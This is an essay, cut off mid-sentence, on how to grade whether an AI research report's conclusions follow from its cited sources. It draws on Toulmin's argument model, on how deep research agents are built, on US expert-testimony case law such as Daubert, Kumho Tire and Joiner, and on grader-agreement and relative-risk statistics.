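# Judging Whether an AI Report's Conclusions Follow from Its Sources

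## The gap between sound sources and unsound conclusions

AI systems now write long, cited research reports on request. People who check these reports mostly check whether each source exists and whether its contents match what the report attributes to it (source fidelity). A report can pass both checks and still recommend something its sources do not support. The inferential gap is the distance between what the sources establish and what the report concludes from them.

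American judges have worked on the same problem for more than three decades, because expert witnesses also cite genuine studies for opinions that those studies don't support. The questions judges ask look like a good start for a rubric (a written list of criteria with scoring levels), but they would work as one only if different graders using them reached the same scores.

Suppose a hospital's managers ask an AI system whether to move staff to a four-day week. Its report concludes that the change "will raise the hospital's output by 8%" and cites three pieces of evidence. Software firms that volunteered to try a four-day week recorded an 8% rise in output. In a survey, nurses expected to be less tired on a shorter week. One ward that tried the new hours treated more patients than before, though nobody tracked a comparison ward that kept the old hours.

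A checker opens all three sources and finds the 8% figure, the nurses' answers and the ward's increase in patients treated, all as cited. The conclusion still does not follow. A software firm can cancel meetings and let work wait until Monday, while a ward needs nurses at three in the morning on a Sunday. The firms that volunteered may well have been the ones that expected to benefit. The survey measured what nurses expected about tiredness, not how many patients they treated. The ward may have got busier because it was winter. The 8% figure comes entirely from the software firms, and the other two sources only make it seem to apply to hospitals.

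People tend to call anything wrong with an AI report a hallucination, but the word then covers at least four different faults. One is an invented source, such as a trial at a hospital that never ran one, which a search would expose. Another is a misreported source. If the software study had found 3% and the report gave 8%, the checker would have to read the study to notice. The hospital report has neither of these faults, but it has two others. First, some of its evidence concerns the wrong population or question. The report uses evidence from software firms to support a conclusion about hospitals, and evidence about tiredness to support a conclusion about output. Lawyers call the missing property fit, which means that a method or body of evidence bears on the particular question at hand. Second, one step lacks a warrant, which is a reason why the evidence supports the conclusion. The ward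 is the right kind of place and patients treated is the right kind of outcome, but the report concludes that the ward treated more patients because of the change and offers nothing to rule out other causes.

Poor fit and a missing warrant overlap, since someone could always try to argue that hospitals behave like software firms. A rough way to distinguish them is by what would fix the report. Poor fit calls for different evidence, whereas a missing warrant may only need an argument, if a good one exists.

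OpenAI drew a coarser version of this distinction when it launched its research tool in February 2025, warning that the tool could hallucinate facts or make incorrect inferences (University of Sydney, 2025). The hospital report contains incorrect inferences but no hallucinated facts.

### Claim, evidence, warrant and qualifier

In *The Uses of Argument*, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin distinguishes between the data and the warrant behind a claim. Someone challenging the claim first asks, "What have you got to go on?" The answer is data, the facts on which the claim rests. A challenger who accepts all of those facts can still ask, "How do you get there?" More facts will not help, because the same question arises about them. The answer has to be a warrant, a general rule that licenses the step from evidence of this kind to claims of this kind.

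In Toulmin's example, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, and the evidence is that he was born in Bermuda. The warrant is that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject, which is based on nationality law. Hardly anyone would state this warrant, since people normally state their evidence and leave their warrants implicit. This makes a report difficult to grade, because citations are attached to evidence and a missing warrant leaves no visible sign on the page.

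One remedy is to write out the warrant, the assumption that connects the evidence to the conclusion. In the hospital report, the warrant is roughly that a shorter week will have the same effect on output at a hospital as it had at software firms that volunteered for it. Few people would accept this assumption, and results from thirty more software firms would strengthen the evidence without making the assumption more plausible.

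Warrants also differ in force. Some justify saying "necessarily", others only "probably" or "presumably", and Toulmin calls that adverb the qualifier. The hospital report doesn't state its qualifier, but the word "will" and the exact figure of 8% imply a strong one. An author can often close the gap between sources and conclusion by claiming less. A careful author could have used the same three sources, with no further research, to say that a four-day week might be worth a trial on several wards, alongside wards that keep the old hours.

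Toulmin points out that a field can assess arguments only if its members accept some warrants, and the accepted warrants vary from field to field. A grader from outside the field may notice a missing warrant that a specialist would consider too ordinary to mention, so two competent graders could disagree about the same sentence.

### How a research agent produces a report

A research agent, often sold as "deep research", is an AI system that searches for sources, reads them and writes a cited report. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the agent to three actions: search, fetch and stop. The agent sends a query to a search engine and gets back a ranked list of titles, addresses and snippets. It then fetches the full text of pages that look useful, and repeats the two steps until it stops. A language model then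 writes the report from the user's question and the pool of pages.

Commercial products add controls to this loop. OpenAI's current help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, describes a research plan that the user can edit before the search begins and a finished report with citations for the user to verify. OpenAI trained the first version with reinforcement learning on browsing and reasoning tasks, which taught it to plan a search, backtrack and cite specific passages, according to its *Introducing deep research* (2025). Vendors differ in the details, but the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that systems increasingly converge on one cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing.

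*Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (Câmara, Slot and Zavrel, 2026) describes a deep research system in enough detail to show where unsound conclusions can arise from sound sources. An "orchestrator" model splits the question into tasks, each with a search query and instructions on what to look for. Several "reader" models extract snippets from the documents in parallel, and an "aggregator" merges the snippets for each task into a mini-report. The orchestrator then either issues more tasks or hands over to a "writer", which combines the mini-reports into the final text. Each snippet carries an identifier derived from its source's web address, so that anyone checking the report can trace a claim to its source.

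The tracing works well for evidence. But the writer works from mini-reports that have been condensed twice, and "these firms volunteered" is the sort of detail that can get lost. The sentence about the hospital's 8% appears in no source, so an identifier at the end of it can only lead to the evidence it was inferred from.

That study's scoring might also miss the problem. Câmara and colleagues gave 20% of the marks for the share of claims with a citation, 10% for the share of citations with a verbatim excerpt and 10% for pitching the answer at the right audience. The remaining 60% went to criteria that experts had written for each question. The hospital report could get full marks on both citation items, and it would lose marks for its conclusion only if an expert had written a criterion that covered it.

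Yu and colleagues did look for errors of substance. They ran two agents on 100 tasks each, one built on GPT-5 and the other on Step-3.5-Flash, both well behind today's best models. GPT-5 also served as the AI judge that graded the reports. It found claims that the retrieved evidence did not support in 25 of the GPT-5 agent's reports and 80 of the Step-3.5-Flash agent's. It found neglected contradictions or lopsided reliance on some sources in 10 and 23 reports, respectively, and drift away from the user's question in 51 and 7. The problems therefore go well beyond bad links, but these counts do not isolate the kind of failure in the hospital report, because an unsupported claim could be either a made-up figure or an unsound conclusion drawn from a correct one.

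### What a judge asks of an expert

In an American federal jury trial the jury decides the disputed facts, but the judge first decides which expert opinions the jury may hear. This is gatekeeping, and it turns on a distinction between admissibility (whether the jury may hear the evidence at all) and weight (how much the evidence should count once they have). Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets the conditions. The witness must have suitable knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. Beyond that, the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) contains four requirements, and the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook for judges, supplies cases for each:

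- (a) The expert's specialized knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a fact in dispute. The Supreme Court has treated this as a matter of relevance and fit.
- (b) The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data. In *Stephens v. Union Pacific Railroad*, two experts blamed a man's cancer on asbestos from his father's work clothes, but neither knew how much asbestos the father had met at work. The appeals court found the basis insufficient.
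- (c) The testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods. In *United States v. Gissantaner*, the appeals court accepted a DNA-matching program after examining its tests, its error rate and its record in more than 50 peer-reviewed articles.
- (d) The opinion shows that the expert applied those principles and methods reliably to the case at hand. In *McGill v. BP*, the expert had studies in which chemicals from an oil spill harmed people's breathing. The studies did not show that the chemicals caused the illnesses this plaintiff had, or what level of exposure it would take, and the courts kept the opinion out.

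*McGill* is the closest of these to the hospital report, because both relied on real studies of the wrong illness. The Supreme Court calls an inferential gap in expert testimony an "analytical gap", and courts can exclude the testimony if the gap is too great.

The side that offers an expert must show that each requirement is more likely than not satisfied, but it does not have to show that the expert is right. In *Elosu v. Middlefork Ranch*, a trial judge excluded a fire investigator's opinion as speculative and at odds with eyewitness accounts. The appeals court reversed, because weighing the evidence was not the judge's job as gatekeeper. The same distinction between whether a conclusion is supported and whether it is true suits AI reports. The hospital's output might rise by 8% next year even though the report had no good grounds for predicting it. A grader who marks a report down merely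 because its answer sounds doubtful makes the same mistake as the trial judge.

The line between admissibility and weight is harder to draw. If an expert has a sufficient basis but has not read every study, the omission is a matter of weight, according to the committee note in the U.S. Code. But in *Taylor v. Bristol Myers Squibb*, which the National Academies also cite, the expert relied on one study and ignored contrary ones without a good reason, and the court held the basis insufficient. Courts can admit testimony despite weaker objections because opposing lawyers will raise them in cross-examination. An AI report usually has no opposing lawyer, so its graders probably need to record both kinds of objection.

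Many courts had admitted too much expert testimony because they treated the sufficiency of an expert's basis, and the way the expert applied a method, as questions of weight for the jury. The 2023 amendment corrected this by writing the "more likely than not" burden into Rule 702. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts such changes, proposed adding the same standard to Rule 104(a), the general rule on admissibility.

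The amendment's other change, to requirement (d), matters more here. The requirement used to be that the expert had reliably applied the method; now the expert's *opinion* must reflect a reliable application. Part of the push came from forensic science. According to *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, an insider's account, Eric Lander, who co-chaired a project for the president's science advisers, wanted a committee note with standards to keep forensic testimony valid and not overstated. Notes can only accompany a real amendment, so Lander asked whether the committee could "change a comma" and attach the note to that, but it could not.

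In its final note on the amendment, the committee requires each opinion to "stay within the bounds of what can be concluded" from the expert's basis and method, because jurors may lack the specialized knowledge to notice when a conclusion goes further. It says forensic experts should not claim absolute certainty when their method is subjective, which in Toulmin's terms is a rule about qualifiers. The committee also tells judges not to nitpick over wording, as long as the basis and method support the claim.

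Appeals courts review these rulings in two steps. They decide for themselves whether the trial judge used the correct legal framework. They overturn the ruling itself only for abuse of discretion, which means a decision can stand even if the appeals judges would have ruled differently. The Supreme Court unanimously settled on that standard in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), according to a case brief from LSU Law. As a result, two trial judges could reach different rulings on much the same testimony, and both rulings could be upheld.

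### Measuring agreement between graders

A rubric has less room for that kind of tolerance, because if a report's score depends heavily on who graded it, the score partly measures the grader. Kappa, the usual statistic for agreement between graders, discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two graders each pass or fail the same 50 reports:

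| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 20 | 8 |
| First grader fails | 7 | 15 |

They agree on 35 of the 50, so observed agreement is 0.70. The first grader passes 28 reports (0.56) and the second passes 27 (0.54). If each handed out passes at those rates without regard to what the reports contained, both would pass a report with probability 0.56 × 0.54, about 0.302, and both would fail it with probability 0.44 × 0.46, about 0.202. Chance agreement is the sum, about 0.505. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that the graders actually cover:

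kappa = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39

So 70% agreement is only about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. When graders pass nearly every report, chance agreement is higher, so the same raw agreement gives a lower kappa. If each grader passed 45 of the 50 reports and they never failed the same one, they would agree on 40, or 80%. Chance agreement would be 82%, so kappa would be slightly below zero.

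Kappa doesn't measure whether the graders are right. Two people who check only citations could agree almost perfectly across a batch of reports, and both would pass the hospital's report.

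## Daubert and Kumho Tire: does the method suit the question?

The two sides in *Daubert*, the case that began modern gatekeeping, disagreed about what followed from the evidence, so checking citations would not have settled it. Two children with limb defects sued the maker of Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug their mothers had taken while pregnant. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused birth defects in humans. The families' eight experts accepted that description of the literature but relied on test-tube and animal studies, the drug's chemical resemblance to suspect substances, and their own recalculations of the published human data.

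The lower courts excluded the families' experts under a 1923 test, which depended only on whether a technique was generally accepted in its field. Justice Blackmun (1993), in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*, held that Rule 702 had displaced that test. A judge now had to decide whether the expert's reasoning or method was scientifically valid, and whether it fit the case, meaning that it could properly be applied to the facts in dispute.

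Blackmun used the phases of the moon to explain fit. Astronomy can establish whether a certain night was dark, which helps a jury decide what a witness could have seen. The same astronomy, though equally sound, doesn't help a jury decide whether someone was likely to behave irrationally that night because the moon was full. Blackmun made an exception for cases where there are credible grounds for linking full moons to irrational behavior.

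For the question of validity, he offered five considerations, now known as the Daubert factors:

- **Testing:** can anyone test the theory or technique, and has anyone done so?
- **Peer review and publication:** have other scientists had a chance to find its flaws? Blackmun did not make this decisive, because some sound work is too new or too specialized to publish.
- **Error rate:** how often does the technique give a wrong answer?
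- **Standards:** do rules govern how people carry out the technique, and does anyone maintain them?
- **General acceptance:** the old test survives as one consideration among several.

All five Daubert factors mainly concern the method in general. The standards factor comes closest to addressing how the method was used in the case, since a laboratory can have an excellent protocol and not follow it. But a technique could do well on every factor and still answer a different question from the one the court has to decide.

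Blackmun called the inquiry flexible and said he was not writing a checklist. He also told judges to look only at principles and methods, not at the resulting conclusions. The law firm Faegre Drinker writes in *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Exclusion of Expert Opinion Based on Unjustified Analogy* (2022) that *Joiner* softened that instruction.

### Why the Ninth Circuit asked for a doubled risk

The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, without deciding whether the Bendectin testimony was admissible. The Ninth Circuit's ruling appears in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1995). Judge Alex Kozinski noted that none of the experts had studied Bendectin's effect on limbs before lawyers hired them, and that none had published their work on the drug. He might still have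 given most of them another chance to defend their methods, but the main problem with their testimony was fit.

California law required the families to prove that Bendectin had more likely than not caused these particular children's defects. Nobody knew how such drugs damage a limb, so the families had to argue from statistics. Limb defects occur in about one birth per thousand without the drug. Among 100,000 births to mothers who took it, one would therefore expect about 100 cases even if the drug were harmless. The relative risk is the rate among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people:

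| Relative risk | Cases per 100,000 exposed births | Cases beyond the expected 100 | Excess as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 300 | 200 | 67% |

If we know only that an affected child's mother took the drug, the last column is a natural estimate of the probability that the drug was responsible. The general formula is (relative risk − 1) / relative risk, which exceeds 50% only when the relative risk exceeds 2. None of the families' population experts said that the relative risk was that high.

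How much a study has to show depends on the conclusion it is used to support. A relative risk of 1.5 might be an excellent reason to put a warning on a drug's packet, but it would be a poor reason to conclude that the drug injured a particular child. A grader who rates sources only as strong or weak will miss this difference.

Most of the experts would say only that Bendectin was "capable of causing" birth defects. The families' lawyers argued that this meant it did cause them. Kozinski answered that a drug could cause some birth defects without having caused these children's. One expert, Dr. Palmer, was willing to say that the drug had injured each child, so that testimony fit the question. But Palmer had only the medical records and the belief that Bendectin causes defects, and never explained how to rule out other causes. The court excluded this testimony too, because Palmer had not justified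 the conclusion.

Later courts adopted the threshold. Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog, quotes a California court that accepted studies linking the diabetes drug Actos to bladder cancer. The hazard ratios (a similar measure that accounts for timing) ranged from 2.54 to 6.97, which by the same arithmetic gives probabilities of about 61% to 86%.

The main objection is that the excess share is only a lower bound on the probability of causation. Courts count an exposure as a cause if, without it, the harm would never have happened or would have happened later. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (2005) uses the same definition and lists confusing the excess share with the probability of causation as a common fallacy.

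An example in *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* (2004), with ages added here, shows the difference. Suppose a man exposed to a chemical dies at 60, while his unexposed but otherwise identical twin dies at 70. A second pair of twins, one exposed and one not, are both still alive when the study ends, with everyone at age 80. One of the two exposed people and one of the two unexposed people have died by then, so the relative risk is 1, which looks like no effect, yet the exposed man who died lost ten years of life to the chemical.

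So a relative risk above 2 can show that causation is more likely than not, as long as nothing relevant distinguishes the plaintiff from the people studied. A figure below 2 leaves the question open, according to *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean ruling about smoking and lung cancer. Kozinski had gone further and said that a figure below 2 tends to disprove causation in the legal sense. That is wrong as a general rule, but it was probably harmless in his case, because a limb defect is present at birth and Bendectin could not have made it appear years earlier. The excess share would understate the share of defects the drug caused only if Bendectin also prevented some defects, and there is no obvious reason to think it did.

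Kozinski conceded a different weakness in a footnote. In his example, smokers have 1.5 times the general population's risk of a birth defect, and drinkers have 1.8 times. The general population includes drinkers, who raise the baseline, so a smoker who never drinks might compare non-drinking smokers with non-drinking non-smokers and find a relative risk above 2. He also accepted that the threshold would deny compensation to some people whom a drug had injured, though a lower threshold would compensate many people whom the drug had not injured.

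Another of Kozinski's footnotes is more relevant to AI reports. Nearly all the families' experts had reread other people's studies and drawn different conclusions from them. For such work, he wrote, it makes little sense to ask whether anyone has tested the technique or what its error rate is. Research agents also work almost entirely by drawing conclusions from other people's studies. Someone could measure an agent's error rate across many reports, but a grader couldn't use that rate to tell whether a particular inference is bad.

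### The tyre that had travelled an unknown distance

The US Supreme Court's *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999) extended judges' gatekeeping of expert testimony from scientists to engineers and everyone else who testifies from specialized knowledge. In July 1993 a rear tyre on Patrick Carmichael's minivan blew out. One passenger died and others suffered severe injuries. The family sued the tyre's maker and distributor, relying on testimony from Dennis Carlson, an engineer who had worked at Michelin for ten years.

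Both sides accepted, for the purposes of the ruling, that the tread had separated from the body of the tyre and that this caused the blowout. Carlson explained the separation by elimination. Unless some rarer cause was at work, he said, it came either from a defect or from misuse, meaning that someone had driven on the tyre while it was underinflated or overloaded. Misuse of that kind overheats a tyre and weakens the bond that holds the tread on. It should also leave signs, and Carlson looked for four:

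- more wear on the tread's shoulder than along its center
- a groove where the tyre's inner edge had pressed too hard against the wheel
- discolored or otherwise deteriorated sidewalls
- marks on the rim flange, the part of the wheel that rests against the side of the tyre

If he found fewer than two, he blamed a defect.

The Carmichaels' tyre showed all four signs of misuse to a limited degree. It was also about five years old, bald in places, and had at least two badly repaired punctures. Carlson judged each sign too slight to count. He discounted the extra shoulder wear, for instance, because it was mostly on one side and he thought misuse would have worn both. The result depended on his visual judgment of how much wear was too much, even though the rule sounded precise.

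Carlson could not say whether the tyre had travelled more than 10,000 miles, or more than 50,000. The US Supreme Court thought a trial judge could reasonably doubt a visual inspection that was precise enough to interpret tiny differences in wear but not to show how far the tyre had travelled. Carlson had formed his first conclusions from photographs. He said that judging an abnormal groove would ideally mean looking at many similar tyres, which he had not done. When lawyers asked how he could tell a misused tyre from one that merely looked misused, he repeatedly answered that his analysis was subjective.

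The family replied that tyre experts routinely inspect tyres by sight and touch, which nobody disputed. But the question before the trial judge was "specific, not general". He had to decide whether Carlson's inspection and his two-sign rule could establish why this tyre had failed, so the Court applied Daubert's questions to that particular use of the method. The record did not show that anyone else in the industry used the rule, or that experts normally drew such fine distinctions about wear, and nobody cited an article that validated the approach.

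Justice Stephen Breyer's opinion for the US Supreme Court also required an expert to bring to court "the same level of intellectual rigor" that experts in the field bring to their ordinary work. Nobody had argued that Carlson would have told Michelin, if he still worked there, that a similar tyre was defective on these grounds. The standard suits people whose skill comes from practice. Breyer gave the example of a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odors at a sniff. A judge could ask whether others in the trade would accept that tester's preparation. The standard is less useful when the whole field is unsound, and Breyer remarked that general acceptance among astrologers proves nothing. To apply the standard, a grader also has to know how the field normally works, which is hard to learn from the report being graded.

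Courts can exclude an expert who applies an accepted method badly. In *Davis v. Lockheed Martin Corporation*, Judge Andrew Brasher (2026) considered claims that solvents from a factory in Orlando had caused multiple sclerosis and Parkinson's disease. The plaintiffs' expert, Daniel Kantor, used the "weight of the evidence" method, which courts accept. It involves gathering a broad range of evidence, comparing rival explanations and inferring the best one. But Kantor never explained how he had sorted the studies or ranked the explanations, and he applied a standard set of causal criteria to only one of the many studies he cited. The appeals court upheld his exclusion. An AI report has much the same fault if it lists thirty studies and then states what "the evidence overall suggests" without explaining how it weighed them.

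Some lawyers doubt that judges are equipped to evaluate experts' methods. Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting in part in *Daubert*, said Rule 702 did not require them to become "amateur scientists". Michael Gottesman, who had argued *Daubert* for the families, raised the same doubt in 1998 in *From Barefoot to Daubert to Joiner*. He argued that an honest expert already knows the opposing views and has rejected them, and he asked why a judge would know better. He suspected that judges really used gatekeeping to keep out experts they thought were lying.

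The same worry applies to a grader who knows less about a subject than the AI system that wrote the report. *Kumho* partly answers it. Nobody needs to be a tyre engineer to see the problem with the mileage, because it came out of Carlson's own testimony. But the grader would need outside help to know whether tyre engineers normally care about uneven shoulder wear.

### From other oil spills to the beaches of Florida

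Experts often take a finding from one setting and apply it to another, and research agents do so constantly. The Eleventh Circuit's *In re Deepwater Horizon BELO Cases* (2022) shows how a court can test that step. Twelve people who had cleaned Florida beaches after BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico blamed the spill for chronic illnesses. Their toxicologist, Patricia Williams, cited studies of other oil spills and of arsenic. The trial judge compared those studies with the workers' situation:

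| | Studies Williams cited | The Florida workers |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | Fresh crude, close to shore | Weathered oil, from a spill about 125 miles offshore |
| Suspected cause | Oil-spill studies that never mentioned fine particles or arsenic | Fine particles and arsenic |
| Illness | Mostly short-term, within a year of exposure | Chronic |
| Arsenic | In drinking water, with skin lesions | In chemicals sprayed to break up the oil, with no claim of skin lesions |

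The differences matter because they could change the result. Oil from the well rose through about a mile of water, which removed some of its more volatile components, according to evidence in *In re Deepwater Horizon BELO Cases* (US District Court for the Northern District of Florida, 2020). Government flight maps put the aerial spraying at least 50 miles offshore. Some workers remembered droplets landing on their skin, and Williams disputed the maps. The judge read the disputed facts in the workers' favor but still excluded the opinion.

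The Eleventh Circuit found no clear error in that ruling. Its opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later panels, and the judges reviewed the ruling only for abuse of discretion. But they called the trial judge's analysis well reasoned. She had wanted evidence that the conditions were comparable, not studies of identical beaches, and if Williams could not supply it, the workers had to find another expert who could. Kozinski had similarly allowed that the Bendectin experts who relied on animal studies could have pointed to some authority for extrapolating to humans.

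## Joiner and EcoFactor: real sources that did not support the expert's opinion

Robert Joiner's experts also reasoned from animals to people, and the studies they cited were real. Joiner worked as an electrician for the city of Thomasville, Georgia, from 1973. To repair a transformer, he had to put his hands and arms into its cooling oil, which sometimes splashed into his eyes and mouth. In 1983 the city discovered that some of this oil contained PCBs, toxic industrial chemicals that Congress had largely banned a few years earlier. Over the next decade the city tested 2,668 transformers. About one in five contained more than 50 parts per million of PCBs, a hazardous level under federal regulations. In 1991, at 37, Joiner learned that he had small-cell lung cancer.

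Joiner had smoked for about eight years, both his parents had smoked, and his mother and an uncle had died of lung cancer. He sued Monsanto, which had made PCBs, along with General Electric and Westinghouse, which made transformers and the fluid inside them. His experts theorized that cigarette smoke had started the cancer and that PCBs and two groups of related chemicals, furans and dioxins, had then "promoted" it. One expert, Arthur Frank, pointed out that lung cancer is extremely rare at 37, even in people who have smoked. That was a good reason to look for a second cause, but it didn't show that PCBs were that cause.

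The experts' case that PCBs contributed to Joiner's cancer relied mainly on two studies of mice and four of people. In *Joiner v. General Electric Co.* (1994), Judge Orinda Evans of the Northern District of Georgia found the studies inadequate and excluded the experts' opinions. An appeals court reversed her decision, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997) that she had been entitled to exclude the opinions.

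### Two studies of mice and four of people

In the mouse experiments, researchers gave the animals a chemical known to start cancers, then PCBs. This matched Joiner's theory rather well, with the first chemical standing in for cigarette smoke, but little else matched. The mice were infants, while Joiner was an adult, and no study had shown the effect in adult mice or in any other species. The mice also developed lung tumors called alveologenic adenomas, not the small-cell cancer that Joiner had.

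The dose and the route differed too. The researchers injected pure PCBs into the animals' abdomens or stomachs, at up to 500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Joiner had touched, and occasionally swallowed, oil that rarely contained more than 500 parts per million. To match the highest mouse dose, he would have had to absorb all the PCBs in his own weight of oil at that concentration. A test of his body fat found 0.3 parts per million, whereas people who have never worked with PCBs average 0.4 or 0.5. Another of his experts, Arnold Schecter, replied that cancer treatment and the passage of time could have lowered the figure. Evans thought a jury could reasonably find that Joiner had been exposed to PCBs, so the remaining dispute was over their effects.

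Joiner's lawyers could have tried to explain why the mouse results should carry over, perhaps with evidence that the effect persists at low doses or that PCBs act on some process common to both kinds of tumor. Instead they defended the use of animal studies in general, which the companies had not ruled out. The U.S. Supreme Court treated this failure to answer as important because it was asking whether these two studies supported the experts' opinions, and nobody had explained how they did.

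Roisman, in the 1999 case comment *The Implications of G.E. v. Joiner for Admissibility of Expert Testimony*, interprets the ruling as entirely about explanation. On that reading, the experts lost because they didn't explain the connection between the studies and their opinion in terms a court could follow, and later experts would respond by writing much longer reports. Longer explanations don't solve the problem for anyone grading AI reports. A language model can take seconds to write a fluent paragraph on why results in mice should apply to people, so the explanation needs evidence of its own.

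The four studies of people fell short in different ways:

| People studied | Lung cancer deaths | Authors' conclusion | Why the courts found it insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers exposed to PCBs at an Italian capacitor plant | More than expected, but not statistically significant | "Apparently no grounds" for linking the deaths to the plant | The authors would not blame PCBs |
| Workers at Monsanto's PCB plant in Illinois | 3 among white men, against 0.94 expected; not statistically significant | Suggested no link | The excess could be chance, and the authors did not blame PCBs |
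| Norwegian cable workers exposed to mineral oil | 10, against 3.9 expected; statistically significant | The oil was probably an important cause, but other oils might differ | The study never mentioned PCBs |
| Japanese people who had eaten contaminated rice oil | More than expected among men; statistically significant | A preliminary report of excess deaths | The victims had taken in other possible carcinogens |

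The three deaths in the Monsanto result are more than triple the expected 0.94, but chance alone would produce three or more about 7% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% cut-off. For the Norwegian figures, the same calculation gives less than 1%. The Norwegian study therefore had much stronger statistical evidence, but it was about a different exposure. Joiner's lawyers had nevertheless called its subjects "PCB exposed workers", a failure of source fidelity that a reader could have caught by opening the study.

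The Italian study is harder to judge. Its authors gave three reasons for not blaming the plant: the numbers were small, the result was not statistically significant, and nobody had suggested such a risk before. Gottesman, who also argued Joiner's case in the Supreme Court, objects that the authors were only describing what their study could establish alone. At least the third reason would be weaker once other studies suggested the same risk. An expert may draw a conclusion that a study's authors rejected, but should tell the reader about the disagreement and give reasons for it. Joiner's lawyers quoted selected passages, and the companies supplied the authors' conclusion.

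The U.S. Supreme Court listed the rice oil in the Japanese study among the other possible carcinogens. But Schecter testified that the oil had carried the PCBs, along with furans and dioxins. The actual problem was that nobody could separate the effects of these three contaminants, and the study hadn't controlled for smoking either. Even Daniel Teitelbaum, another of Joiner's experts, called this evidence "suggestive but not convincing".

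The difficulty would matter less if Joiner had been exposed to all three chemicals, as his experts assumed. Evans rejected that assumption. PCBs can turn into furans when heated enough, according to Schecter to at least 200°C. Joiner remembered transformers arriving at the workshop still smoking, but nobody had offered evidence of their temperature. The appeals court disagreed with Evans about this exposure, and the companies did not contest that part of its decision. The Supreme Court therefore left open whether the experts could testify about the three chemicals together. Roisman complains that the Court tested the studies against a claim the experts never made, that PCBs had acted alone. His criticism seems fair, because anyone judging whether evidence supports a conclusion has to start with the conclusion its author drew.

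### Why method and conclusion are "not entirely distinct"

A line in *Daubert* favored Joiner. Blackmun had told judges to look only at an expert's principles and methods, and Evans had plainly disagreed with the experts' conclusions. Chief Justice Rehnquist answered, for the U.S. Supreme Court, that conclusions and methodology "are not entirely distinct from one another". He wrote that experts commonly extrapolate from existing data, but a court need not admit an opinion that only the expert's *ipse dixit* (Latin for "he himself said it", a claim resting on the speaker's authority alone) connects to the data. A judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion.

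Two experts could each gather every relevant study, assess the studies by the same accepted criteria, and reach opposite conclusions about whether a chemical causes cancer. If judges could examine only the method, both experts would pass, whatever they concluded. The step from the studies to the conclusion is part of the reasoning, and nobody can check it without looking at both the studies and the conclusion.

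The phrase "analytical gap" came from *Turpin v. Merrell Dow*, an earlier Bendectin case that Evans had quoted. The appeals court accepted that researchers might have run the animal experiments properly. But nobody had clearly explained why the doses given to rats and rabbits would show that the drug probably harmed children whose mothers took it as prescribed.

Rehnquist wrote only that a court "may" find the gap too great, and that Evans had acted within her discretion in finding it so. Justice Stevens, who dissented from this part of the ruling, pointed out that the Court had not said it would have been wrong to admit the same testimony. Gottesman predicted that lawyers would submit identical statements from the same expert to several judges and get conflicting rulings.

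Justice Breyer agreed with the majority but wrote separately that judges, who are not scientists, have to make subtle decisions about scientific reasoning. He noted that a mistake could drive a useful chemical off the market or leave a harmful one on it. He encouraged judges to get help, for example by questioning experts at pretrial hearings, hiring specially trained law clerks, or appointing their own experts. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had suggested in a brief that scientific organizations could recommend experts to appoint.

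Gottesman thought the idea had merit but worried that choosing the expert could amount to choosing the outcome, because many scientists are committed to one theory or another, and many depend on companies for research money or advise the agencies that regulate those companies. He also noticed that Breyer's concern about banning the wrong chemicals doesn't establish which mistake is worse when the science is unsettled. More science won't answer that question, yet how much support to demand depends partly on the answer.

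### Whether weak studies can support a conclusion together

Stevens agreed that each of Joiner's studies was unpersuasive by itself, which the experts had never disputed. They had used the "weight of the evidence" method, relying on all the studies together, while Evans had examined them one by one. Stevens thought an expert could reasonably infer from the Italian and Monsanto studies, along with others, that PCBs promote lung cancer. He also doubted that anyone could appraise the experts' reasoning from the record, because they had relied on the work of at least thirteen researchers and it contained only one of those studies. Evans had mostly worked from excerpts in the lawyers' briefs.

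The majority said the studies were insufficient "whether individually or in combination", but, as Gottesman points out, it never explained why the combination failed.

The philosopher Susan Haack has made the general case for judging evidence jointly. She compares it to a crossword, in which an entry that would be a guess by itself becomes almost certain once it fits several others. Stevens's objection to Evans's ruling also applies to tools that split an AI report into single claims and check each one separately.

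Some simple statistics support Haack. Suppose three independent studies each find an excess of cancer that chance alone would produce 10% of the time. None is statistically significant by itself, but Fisher's method, a standard way to combine such results, puts the chance of getting three like that at about 3%, which is significant. Combining studies can reduce the role of luck, but it can't fix a flaw that all of them share, so three studies of mineral oil would still not be studies of PCBs. In Joiner's case, more data might have fixed the main weakness of the Monsanto study, but the Norwegian study needed other evidence to be relevant at all.

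Combining claims can also weaken an argument. If a conclusion requires two independent claims to be true and each is 70% likely, the chance that both are true is only 49%. Several pieces of evidence add up when each separately supports the same claim, but not when the conclusion requires all of them to be true.

The First Circuit's *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products Group, Inc* (2011) is the leading decision in favor of judging evidence jointly. Brian Milward, a refrigeration technician, had worked around products containing benzene and developed acute promyelocytic leukemia (APL). APL is a rare subtype of acute myeloid leukemia (AML). The question at this stage was only whether benzene can cause APL in anyone. Martyn Smith, a toxicologist, said that it can, and offered five lines of evidence:

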